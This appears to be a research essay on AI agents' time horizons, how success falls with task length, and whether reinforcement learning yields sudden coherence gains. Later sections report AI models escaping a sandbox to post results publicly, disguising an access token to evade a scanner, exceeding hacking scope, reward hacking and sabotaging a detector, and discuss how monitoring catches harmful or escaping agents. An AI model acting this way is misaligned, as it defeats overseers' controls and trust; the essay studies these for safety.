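The two families have since moved closer together. In dprkay's fits, the Opus line rises by about 35 points a year and the Mythos line by 27 to 29, so they would soon cross if both continued. One explanation is that Anthropic can now train Opus models on the outputs of Mythos. On this view, part of the jump came from Anthropic introducing a stronger family of models, and the older family is catching up. Later models have held the higher level, so the step passes that test. It is less clear whether the step exceeds the measurement error, and dprkay allows that the whole pattern may be noise because the error bars are so wide.

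Even taken at face value, the jump is modest. Making six months of progress in two puts Anthropic about four months ahead of its old schedule. METR's time horizons separately show a similar lead. The trend from Opus 4.5, which doubles every 4.3 months, predicts about 10 hours for Mythos Preview, and the measured 17.4 hours is about three and a half months ahead of that. A lead of that size could disrupt plans for testing the next model, but it is far smaller than a jump from agents that lose track of their task within an hour to agents that can work for a year.

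### Growth faster than exponential

Horizons could also accelerate without a jump at any particular model. In exponential growth every doubling takes the same time. In faster-than-exponential growth each doubling takes less time than the one before, and this can have startling consequences. If the next doubling takes 4.3 months and every later one takes 10% less than its predecessor, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

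4.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 43 months

The horizon would become infinite in about three and a half years. An infinite horizon would only mean that task length no longer limits what the agent can do. This could happen, for example, if very long projects break up into shorter ones, as Cotra suggests they may.

Horizons could also grow faster than exponentially if better models speed up the development of their successors, since each doubling would then take less time than the last. According to Bot Mutiny, METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, though METR calls that judgement substantially uncertain. Steady growth on the capabilities index corresponds to exponential growth in horizons, so, as dprkay points out, a series of increasingly steep straight lines on the index means faster-than-exponential growth in horizons. He guesses that Anthropic's rate of progress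 was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the old rate.

Early predictions of this kind did badly. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, included a faster-than-exponential curve on which the 80% horizon reached four hours by the end of that year. When GPT-5 scored 25 minutes, a commenter replying to tdo called it strong evidence against the curve. The commenter was right about 2025, which ended with GPT-5.2 at 66 minutes. In April 2026, Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours, still below the curve's four hours for the end of 2025.

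METR compared the alternatives for models up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. But in Epoch AI's tests, which run a year later, several faster-than-exponential curves predict almost as well as the pair of straight lines. Growth may also run into limits. dprkay suspects that reinforcement learning already takes such a large share of training computation that developers may be unable to double it again, and spending on AI for each researcher can double only a few more times before it becomes unaffordable.

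A year of measurements would do little to distinguish these possibilities. In the example above, the accelerating horizon grows about 10.6-fold in 13 months, while one that doubles every 4.3 months grows eightfold. That difference of a third is small compared with the uncertainty in METR's estimate for Mythos Preview, where the top of the interval is more than six times the bottom. Longer test tasks should narrow such intervals, but Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

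## How fast does success fall with task length, and how reliable must a dangerous agent be?

An agent with a 12-hour time horizon fails half of its 12-hour tasks. That success rate would be too low for an accountant, but it might be high enough for a thief who can try again after failing. How dangerous such an agent is depends on how its success rate changes with task length and what happens to it when it fails.

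### The half-life model

The simplest answer to the first question comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he supposes that an agent runs the same small risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, counted in the time a person would need. Statisticians call this risk the hazard rate. If it is constant, success decays the way a radioactive element does, and the 50% horizon T is the agent's half-life:

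P(success on a task of length t) = 0.5^(t/T)

Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The chance of failure per hour is also constant, so an agent that has worked for ten hours without failing is as likely to fail in the next hour as it was in the first.

To find the task length at which the agent succeeds with probability p, set the formula equal to p and take logarithms:

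t = T × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

This model predicts 80% success on tasks of length 0.322 T and 99% success on tasks of length 0.0145 T, where T is the agent's 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, so its predicted horizon is 3.9 hours at 80% success, 1.8 hours at 90% and about ten minutes at 99%. Each additional nine of reliability shortens the horizon by a factor of roughly ten, so at 99.9% it is about one minute.

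These gaps can also be read as delays. The 99% horizon is about six doublings behind the 50% horizon. At the seven-month doubling time Ord used, agents would reach 99% reliability on a given task three and a half to four years after reaching 50%. At the latest reported doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay would be about 22 months.

Ord compared his curves with METR's results for six agents and judged that they fitted roughly as well as METR's own, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. He took the fit as a hint that success may fall with task length because a long task is a chain of smaller ones, all of which the agent has to get right, and agents are poor at recovering when they get one wrong.

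### Real curves are flatter

The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours for Opus 4.6, but METR measured 70 minutes, less than a third of that. The table compares the half-life model with a logistic curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through the two measured points.

| Human time for the task | Half-life model | Curve through the measured points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% | 93% |
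| 70 minutes | 93% | 80% |
| 3.9 hours | 80% | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 25% | 40% |
| 48 hours | 6% | 30% |
| 120 hours | 0.1% | 20% |

The agent does worse than the half-life model predicts on short tasks and better on long ones. The bottom rows of the table matter most for judging the risk from long plans. Under the half-life model, an agent has almost no chance of completing a project that would take a person three working weeks, while on the other curve it succeeds one time in five. The last two rows are guesses, because they cover tasks longer than METR's longest.

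Hamilton (2026), a blog post reanalysing METR's data, adds a second number to Ord's formula:

P(success) = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

If k is 1, this is the half-life model. The hazard rate falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model and for the people METR had timed. This persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, where he put k at about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people. When k is 0.6, the hazard rate ten hours into a task is 40% of what it was after one hour. On a task ten times as long as the 50% horizon, the success rate would be 0.1% with a constant hazard rate, 6% for a typical AI agent and 20% for people.

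The human results in Ord's first essay already seemed not to fit a constant failure rate. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant failure rate would give 0.4%. (The essay gives 6.25%, which is the right figure for six hours.) People may be better at catching their own mistakes. The data may also mix strong and weak engineers, with the strong ones accounting for most of the successes on long tasks.

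Part of the flatness comes from how the curve is fitted, because a few failures on trivial tasks make the whole curve shallower. In a March analysis for METR (2026), Alexander Barry changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to nine because the curve became steeper. Errors in the recorded times humans take on the tasks probably also lower the 80% horizon.

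Nobody knows the 99% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time, to within a factor of ten. Hamilton's curve fit seven models better than METR's, and METR's fit seven others better, but Ord notes that Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long. An agent that fails more than 1% of even trivial tasks has no 99% horizon.

### Does an agent get steadier as it goes?

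If the hazard rate fell during a task, an agent that had survived the first day of a harmful plan would be more likely to finish it. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curves can't establish that the rate falls, because they pool tasks of unequal difficulty.

Suppose an agent has a constant half-life of 40 hours on one kind of job and four hours on another, and gets equal numbers of each. When the jobs take 12 hours, it completes 81% of the easier ones and 12.5% of the harder ones, or 47% overall. When they take 24 hours, it completes 66% and 1.6%, or 34% overall. A single half-life that gave 47% at 12 hours would give only 22% at 24. The overall half-life lengthens as the jobs get longer, even though the half-life for each kind stays constant. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first essay.

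Repeated runs can help to separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant throughout a task, an agent is as likely to succeed twice in a row on a 12-hour task as once on a 24-hour task of the same kind. If the early hours are the riskiest, double successes should be rarer than successes on the 24-hour task, because the agent has to get through those hours twice. If risk builds up over time, double successes should be more common.

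Zhao ran this comparison on METR's data and found no model for which double successes were clearly rarer. They were more common for all five of the leading models in the older data set, which suggests a rising hazard rate. In the newer data set, nine of the ten leading models showed the same pattern when Zhao used all tasks, but none did when he used only tasks that people had been timed on. The method also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length, which METR's data can't confirm. And an apparent rise might only mean that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people. That leaves no evidence that agents grow steadier, and weak evidence that they don't.

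The essay *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length like a chess rating instead of modelling the task as a chain of steps, so a two-day task is a stronger opponent than a two-hour one. In the simplest version, an agent with a 50% horizon of T completes a task of length t with probability T/(T + t), which makes its 80% horizon a quarter of its 50% horizon. METR measured almost exactly this ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 80% and 50% horizons were 15 and 59 minutes. On this view, an agent fails a long task because something in it is too hard, and getting better at correcting its mistakes would help less than Ord's account suggests.

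Experiments that make the same task longer avoid some of these problems. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) covers 10,664 runs on tasks of adjustable length. Constant-rate decay fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success fell past a threshold length, and strong models stayed nearly perfect until they reached it. The type of task mattered almost as much as the model. Ord's original idea therefore holds up fairly well where each step resembles the last. Where there is a threshold, testers can't tell from a flawless result at 50 steps how close a model is to its limit.

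### What repairing mistakes is worth

Suppose 1% of an agent's steps contain an error that would ruin the result. Over 100 steps it succeeds 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the time, or 37%. If it repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in a thousand does lasting damage, and its success rises to 90%. With error rate e and repair rate r, the number of steps it can take with even odds of success is approximately

0.69 / (e × (1 − r))

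If an agent has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, and any unrepaired error ruins the task, it has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. If it repairs 90% of its errors, it has the same chance of completing about 690 steps, and repairing 95% doubles that number. Once an agent fixes most of its mistakes, repairing a few percent more can therefore let it complete much longer plans.

The patient agent in the earlier 20-step example got each step right 80% of the time, so it finished only 1.2% of its plans. If it repaired half its errors, it would finish 12%, which is about the rate at which seeking power became worthwhile for an agent with a discount factor of 0.99.

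Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) make a similar calculation for single-step accuracy in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Going from 99% to 99.5% doubles the number of steps a model can chain together, even though the gain looks trivial on a test of short questions. To test whether real models behave this way, they designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total.

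Nearly all the models did the first step perfectly, but within 15 turns even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, was getting fewer than half of its totals right. Sinha and colleagues also measured accuracy at each turn, scoring a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. This accuracy also fell as the run went on.

The researchers suspected that the models were imitating their own mistakes. To test this, they put a chosen share of wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the record had no errors, the largest models were nearly perfect. The more errors the researchers planted, the more new ones the models made, and increasing model size didn't prevent this. Language models learn to continue text plausibly, so a record full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

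Reasoning models didn't have this problem. Versions of Qwen3 that think before answering were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. That could be because reinforcement learning had rewarded them for correct answers, or because their earlier reasoning was removed from the record and they worked out each answer from scratch. Deleting old turns helped the ordinary models too, but telling them to check their work didn't fully solve the problem.

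Written reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models managed no more than six. With it, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. These models are more than a year old, and adding numbers is very different from running a company. But the experiment shows that a model can fail at a long task even when the steps are clear.

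### How often agents recover

Agents recover from about half of their errors in ordinary computer work. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,259 recorded runs and found 1,403 errors, such as typing an airport code into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every one.

| Agent's model | Work | Errors repaired unaided |
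|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop | 60.9% |
| GPT-5 | Web | 32.8% |

The web result isn't directly comparable because the tasks and the scaffold were different. The median repair took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, though one took 78. Between the two Claude models, the share of errors left unrepaired fell from 54% to 34%. By the formula above, that drop alone would let an agent go 1.6 times as far, or about two thirds of a doubling.

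Agents that repaired all their errors finished 60.0% of their tasks, compared with 20.6% for those that repaired none and 18.0% for those that repaired only some. This is roughly what we would expect if, as in Ord's chain of steps, one unrepaired error ruins the result however many others the agent has fixed. Some of the difference must come from easy tasks, where errors are easier to fix and success is more likely anyway.

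Duan and colleagues also found that after recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of errors of other types. This is more encouraging than the running-sum experiment, where past errors made new ones more likely. Having a record of the earlier repair may help the agent, but some types of error may also be easier to fix regardless of experience.

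Small models are much worse at correcting their own mistakes. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B later repaired 18.7% of its faulty steps, and corrected every error in only 14.2% of the runs that contained any. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* compared failed runs and found that newer models adapted to mistakes, while GPT-4 tended to repeat actions that didn't work.

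The software around the model can repair some errors. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves copies of both the agent's context and its working environment, so that the agent can return to an earlier point while keeping what it learned from the failed attempt. This raised success on long engineering tasks. It works because the researchers control the environment. An agent can restore a folder this way, but it can't undo its effects on people, such as a security team noticing an alarm.

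### How reliable must a harmful plan be?

METR's tests allow an agent any number of mistakes along the way if the final result is right. Someone trying to do harm usually has less freedom, because other people may notice the mistakes.

Suppose each attempt at something harmful has a 1% chance of success and failures cost nothing. After 300 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%. Now suppose each failure also has a 10% chance of ending the attempts for good, because someone notices and shuts the agent off. If p is the chance of success on each attempt and c is the chance that a failure is the last, then

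P(success before being stopped) = p / (p + (1 − p) × c)

This comes to 0.01/0.109, or only about 9%, even if the agent would otherwise go on trying for ever.

| Success per attempt | 1% of failures end it | 10% end it | 50% end it | Every failure ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 92% | 53% | 18% | 10% |
| 50% | 99% | 91% | 67% | 50% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

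When the agent's chance of success on each attempt (p) and the chance of catching each failure (c) are both small, its odds of success are roughly p to c. Doubling c therefore protects people about as well as halving p, and people can do it without knowing how capable the agent is.

The first calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but METR's repeated runs suggest that this is often wrong. Nguyen and Fithian observed that 83% of the sets of repeated runs ended the same way every time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. In an analysis that Zhao cites, the horizon for four successes in a row was on average only about 2.4 times shorter than for one. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the four-success horizon would be about five hours. If runs were independent, it would be about 45 minutes, based on the measured curve for Opus 4.6.

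A 1% success rate may mean that the agent always succeeds against one target in a hundred and never against the others. Trying the same target 300 times would then be no more likely to succeed than trying it once, but trying 300 different targets would give a 95% chance of at least one success. A criminal using an agent against small businesses can try many targets. An agent trying to escape from one company's data centre has only one, though it may be able to vary its approach.

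An agent needs very little reliability to cause harm when any one of many runs can cause it. In the hacking exercise described earlier, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its permitted scope in nine of 43 runs. At that rate, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 13 runs will do so, and one is enough to affect a real organisation.

The length of job an attacker can give an agent also depends on the shape of the curve. If the half-life model is right, an attacker who accepts a 10% chance of success can give a 40-hour job to an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. On the flatter curve, the job could be one that would take a person about three months. Both figures lie beyond the tasks METR has tested, so they mostly show that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to what attackers who don't mind failing could use an agent for.

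Secrecy, by contrast, raises the reliability an agent needs. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each of which works half the time. An agent that gets one try at each step finishes about once in a thousand attempts, while one that can retry freely will eventually finish. If each failure has a 1% chance of exposing the agent and ending the plan, it finishes 90% of the time. If the chance is 10%, it finishes only 39% of the time. Correcting mistakes makes agents much better at ordinary work, but it helps less under surveillance, because a mistake can expose the agent even if the agent could have fixed it.

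Hiding a goal for a long time is even harder. An agent that gives itself away in one conversation in 1,000 has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 conversations undetected, and almost no chance of getting through 10,000. Splitting the work among many instances doesn't help if any one of them can expose the rest. These slips protect people only if someone recognises them when they happen and acts on them.

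How much a given success rate matters therefore depends on the job. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, and reliability is a good example. A rise from 0% to 1% makes no difference to a shop that wants its records moved, but someone who can retry freely against many targets goes from having no chance to being nearly certain of succeeding at least once.

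An agent needs high reliability when it has only one chance, when people are watching for failures, or when it has to stay hidden for a long time. An attempt to take power from people who can still switch the agent off would probably meet all three conditions at some stage. Theft, fraud and attacks on poorly defended computers often meet none of them, so even an agent that usually fails can do serious damage in these ways.

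## Could reinforcement learning on long tasks produce sudden gains in coherence?

How quickly agents go from usually failing at a long task to usually finishing it depends partly on how developers train them. Today's agents learn much of how to work through long tasks from reinforcement learning. In theory, a model's success rate on a class of tasks can stay near zero for a long time during this training, then rise to nearly 100% within a single training run.

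### One score for hundreds of actions

Suppose a developer trains the migration agent by starting 16 copies on the same job. Each copy works until it declares the job done, and a checking program then compares the two databases and gives the run a score of 1 or 0. If four runs pass, the average score is 0.25. The developer adjusts the model so that each action in a run becomes more or less likely, in proportion to

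the run's score − the group's average score

Every action in the four passing runs gets a push of +0.75, and every action in the other twelve gets −0.25. The developer then runs a new batch with the adjusted model and repeats the process thousands of times on many jobs.

The difficulty is that the push applies to every action in a run, whether or not it helped. An hour of pointless column renaming becomes more likely if the run passes, and 299 good actions become less likely if one bad action makes the run fail. These errors cancel out over many runs, but the number needed can be huge. If half of all runs pass and one choice changes the chance of passing by d, distinguishing its effect from luck takes roughly 4/d² runs, which is 400 for a ten-percentage-point change and 40,000 for a one-point change. Long tasks contain many choices with effects as small as one point, and each run may take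 hours.

### Why gains could come suddenly

The problem is worse when success is rare. If all the copies fail, every score equals the average, and the developer has paid for runs that don't change the model. If a model solves a task once in 10,000 tries, a batch of 64 copies will contain no successes more than 99% of the time. If it solves the task once in 20 tries, 96% of batches will contain both successes and failures.

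A simple model shows what this does to the pace of learning. Assume that one adjustable number inside the AI controls its chance of success, p. Training moves that number at a speed proportional to p(1 − p), and a given movement changes p by an amount that is also proportional to p(1 − p). The speed of improvement is therefore

dp/dt = [p(1 − p)]²

The last column of the table comes from solving this equation, with time in arbitrary units.

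| Success rate | Batches of 64 with both passes and failures | Training time since 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 9,005 |
| 1 in 100 | 47% | 9,909 |
| 1 in 20 | 96% | 9,993 |
| 1 in 2 | nearly 100% | 10,017 |
| 19 in 20 | 96% | 10,042 |

Raising the model's success rate from 0.01% to 5% takes more than 99% of training, and the rise from 5% to 95% happens in the last half of one percent. Some methods make updates larger when successes are rare by dividing each update by the standard deviation of scores in the group. The slow stretch is then about 12 times as long as the fast one, instead of 200 times, so the curve still bends sharply.

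Small gains on short tasks can get a model past the stage where training on long tasks makes slow progress. An agent that gets each step right 91.2% of the time, and never repairs an error, finishes a 100-step task about once in 10,000 tries. It finishes a 10-step task 40% of the time, so it can learn a great deal from those. If practice on 10-step tasks raises its accuracy to 97% per step, it will finish the 100-step task about once in 20 tries, which is often enough for training on long tasks to start working.

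Overall progress could still be smooth even if individual tasks improve suddenly. If 200 tasks start at 200 different success rates, each will improve suddenly at a different time, and the average may rise smoothly. Developers also tend to fix the most common failures first and those that appear only late in a long run afterwards, which would produce steady growth in task length. A jump in general coherence would require many long tasks to depend on the same missing skill, such as noticing when a plan has stopped working, so that they all improve at once.

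### Training experiments

The clearest published example of this pattern comes from small programming puzzles. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained models on families of problems that the models had never solved in many attempts. After a long period of almost no reward, success rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The researchers had to help the models start learning, for example by first giving partial credit for each test a program passed. The skills involved were also much narrower than those needed to run a project for a week.

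Training on longer work has also produced large gains. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) started with an open model from Alibaba that repaired 11% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified. Fine-tuning it on its own successful attempts raised that to 20%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 39%. This shows that reinforcement learning works on tasks with dozens of steps, but it is little evidence about sudden gains, because a model that already succeeds one time in nine is well past the slow stretch of training.

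In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) addressed the slow stretch by chaining primary-school mathematics problems together so that each answer fed into the next. They scored only the final answer and lengthened the chains as the model improved. The training also raised accuracy on harder, competition-style problems by a factor of up to 2.06. Gradually lengthening the tasks keeps success common enough for the model to learn from, and should make progress smoother than the simple equation suggests. Developers have a strong commercial reason to train this way where they can.

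### Does the record since 2024 fit?

Task length began growing faster at about the time that reasoning models appeared, and reinforcement learning is central to training these models. But Epoch AI cautions that several changes came within the same few months. Companies used more reinforcement learning, and models began writing out their reasoning and using more computing power on each answer, so the timing alone can't establish how much each change contributed.

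Comparing OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 comes close to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that the two models were about equally good at predicting text before reinforcement learning, yet scored 127 and 149 on a general capability scale. At the rate that models without reasoning had been improving, that 22-point gain would have taken almost four years, but the two models came out less than a year apart. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, though o3 also does far more reasoning per question.

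Companies sped up at different times, which gives another way to test the explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 while Anthropic's did not change. Anthropic's rate doubled in late 2025. Perhaps large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning reached Anthropic later. The other leading explanation is that coding agents now speed up Anthropic's research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) infers from METR's estimates that AI assistance makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. nostalgebraist replies that coding agents can't have caused OpenAI's very similar speed-up, because they weren't good enough in 2024. This is a fair reason to doubt that Anthropic's speed-up needs a separate explanation, but two speed-ups of similar size can have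 different causes.

If reinforcement learning was responsible, the faster growth might not last. A company that uses 1% of its training computation for reinforcement learning can increase that tenfold without much trouble, but one that already uses half cannot. For this reason, an analysis of METR's January 2026 figures predicted that growth would slow during 2026 and return to the old seven-month doubling time by the end of the year or in 2027.

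Growth in time horizons has not slowed so far. If the doubling time had returned to seven months right after Claude Opus 4.5, the best horizon in September 2026 would have been about 13 hours, a third of the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra. The analysis that predicted a slowdown in 2026 also said that AI help with research might keep the pace up. Its forecast for 2027 could still come true, but the 2026 slowdown did not happen, and something besides a one-time increase in reinforcement learning may have contributed to the growth.

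### The pretraining explanation

Pretraining is the earlier stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a vast collection of it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to measure the result with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Show the model the first three words, note the probability it gives to "chocolate", and take the negative logarithm. Averaging this over many tokens gives the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity:

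loss = −average of ln(probability given to the actual next token)

A model that gives the right token a 50% chance scores 0.69, and one that gives it 90% scores 0.11, so lower is better.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of 13 of the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. This means the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token had been growing by 2% a year and is now growing by 17% a year.

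Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's progress over that period must have come almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the switch to reasoning, so better pretraining can't explain the acceleration of 2024. Better pretraining is a much stronger candidate for keeping growth fast in 2026, when reinforcement learning alone was expected to run short of computing power.

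But METR researchers found no break in either Epoch AI's capability index or their own when the trend in loss changed, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long reasoning, as well as in raw prediction. On this account, OpenAI's models improved first mainly by using their output better and then mainly by predicting better, and the overall trend stayed roughly straight.

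The sharp fall in loss also has more ordinary possible explanations. Ord suspects that the shape of the graph comes from how OpenAI measured it. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up, applying two years of accumulated research to a backlog of unused computing power. That would make the recent rate of improvement temporary. gw doesn't insist that this happened, but considers it the default explanation until someone offers a better one.

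OpenAI and Anthropic weigh pretraining and reinforcement learning differently. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which released OpenAI's losses, describes other methods as mostly "harnessing" intelligence from pretraining. Kaplan, his counterpart at Anthropic, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. Techkoll quotes Kaplan's view that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability while hardly changing the loss.

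According to the best estimate, roughly half of recent progress in open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, came from outside pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov used pretraining loss and release date to predict the capability scores of 19 such models released between January 2025 and July 2026. With loss held constant, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, or 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models.

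The two explanations can also work together. Suppose better pretraining lifts a model's success rate on some class of long tasks from one in 10,000 to one in 100. Nobody would notice this on a chart of capabilities, because the model would still fail nearly every time. But the table above shows that this improvement covers about 99% of the training time needed to get from one in 10,000 to one in two. Reinforcement learning that had achieved nothing with the old model would work quickly with the new one. A steady fall in pretraining loss could therefore lead to a sudden gain in coherence, and neither the loss nor the earlier model's failures would give much warning.

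Users may notice a sudden gain even if models improve steadily during training, because a given job requires a minimum level of skill. Willison felt that with GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, steady improvement had crossed "an invisible capability line" and many harder coding problems suddenly became feasible. This is one programmer's impression, but it fits that explanation.

Sudden gains are more likely in work that a program can score within hours than in work such as winning people's trust over months. This is because reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America reports.

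### Training an agent not to give up

Scoring only the final result also affects how an agent responds to obstacles. Suppose the migration agent finds the old database locked. If it stops and tells the shop, it scores 0. If it looks for a way around the lock, it has perhaps a 5% chance of finishing and scoring 1. Unless the checker penalises the workaround, training favours trying it, and the habit can spread to jobs where the lock is deliberate.

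OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods, the same one that disproved a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. When earlier models ran into the limits of their sandbox, the sealed environment where they work, they stopped and returned to the user, but this model often kept trying.

In one test, OpenAI had the model work on a public benchmark, where the aim is to use the fewest possible steps to train a small language model, and told it to post the results only to Slack, the company's messaging system. The benchmark came with instructions to post results to GitHub, a public site. The model followed those instructions instead. It spent an hour looking for a flaw in the sandbox, found one and posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

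In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. It wrote that it was doing this to get past the scanner. OpenAI paused access to the model after such incidents. Investigators called an internal OpenAI model involved in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face "highly-persistent". That model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so unusual size probably doesn't explain its persistence.

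These cases show a dangerous kind of coherence without any goal for the distant future. The model was trying to finish its assignment, and it kept trying through an hour of failed attempts. They also show how a small change in persistence can produce a large change in results, since a model that gave up after 50 minutes would not have gotten out or posted anything.

Training can also make long runs safer. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well as runs got longer, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. This supports the suspicion, raised earlier about the "Hot Mess" results, that some apparent misalignment is forgetting. Forgetting doesn't explain the token case, where the model knew about the restriction and worked around it.

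### Does reward hacking spread?

A persistent agent is more worrying if training has also changed what it is trying to do. The strongest evidence that training can do this comes from an Anthropic experiment that MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues reported in November 2025 in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending the test program early so that it reports success. Then they trained the model with reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training that could be cheated in these ways.

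The model learned to cheat, as expected. At the same point in training, its behaviour got sharply worse on tests for very different kinds of misconduct, such as cooperating with criminals and pretending to share its developers' aims, which nobody had trained it to do. When the researchers asked it to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. One likely reason is that the model had learned from human writing that cheating goes with other bad conduct.

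Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but it remained misaligned in agent tasks. Telling the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable in that setting worked better. The model still cheated, but the cheating led to far less misbehaviour of other kinds.

The experiment combines a sudden gain with a change in goals. Reinforcement learning quickly amplifies a trick that always earns full marks once a model has stumbled on it a few times. But the researchers supplied the tricks and chose tasks where they worked, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often. They also didn't show that the model would pursue one harmful aim through a long plan. It committed sabotage in one case out of eight, which looks more like an unreliable tendency than a steady purpose.

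### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), working mostly at Google DeepMind, proposed a way to get capable agents without training them to plan their own long-term schemes. Their method, *MONA*, is short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the final score affects how likely every earlier action becomes. Under MONA, it doesn't. Each action earns only

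immediate reward + an overseer's judgement of how useful the action looks for the future

The overseer can think months ahead, but the agent gains nothing by setting up a later result that the overseer wouldn't have approved of. This resembles the hourly reviews that Greenblatt suggested in his reply to Soares.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program itself. With ordinary training, it learned to write easy tests that its code would pass. In another, a simple agent in a grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera would then see the box and end the episode. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with a box and keep collecting rewards. MONA prevented both behaviors, even though the researchers had not told the overseer how to detect them.

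MONA does not prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as typing a false total into a log. It also requires a person or another AI to judge individual steps, and the agent can learn only strategies whose value this overseer recognises in advance. For example, the overseer would disapprove of a strong opening move that looks like a mistake, whereas ordinary training would reward the move for leading to a win.

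Because MONA scores each step, an agent training on a long task gets useful feedback even if it would finish the whole task only once in 10,000 tries. This avoids the long stretch without progress that is one reason to expect a sudden jump in coherence. But the published tests used small tasks. A company that used MONA while its competitors trained on final results would also have to accept that its agents might miss profitable strategies that its reviewers can't yet understand.

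## How much long-run coherence comes from memory and software around the model?

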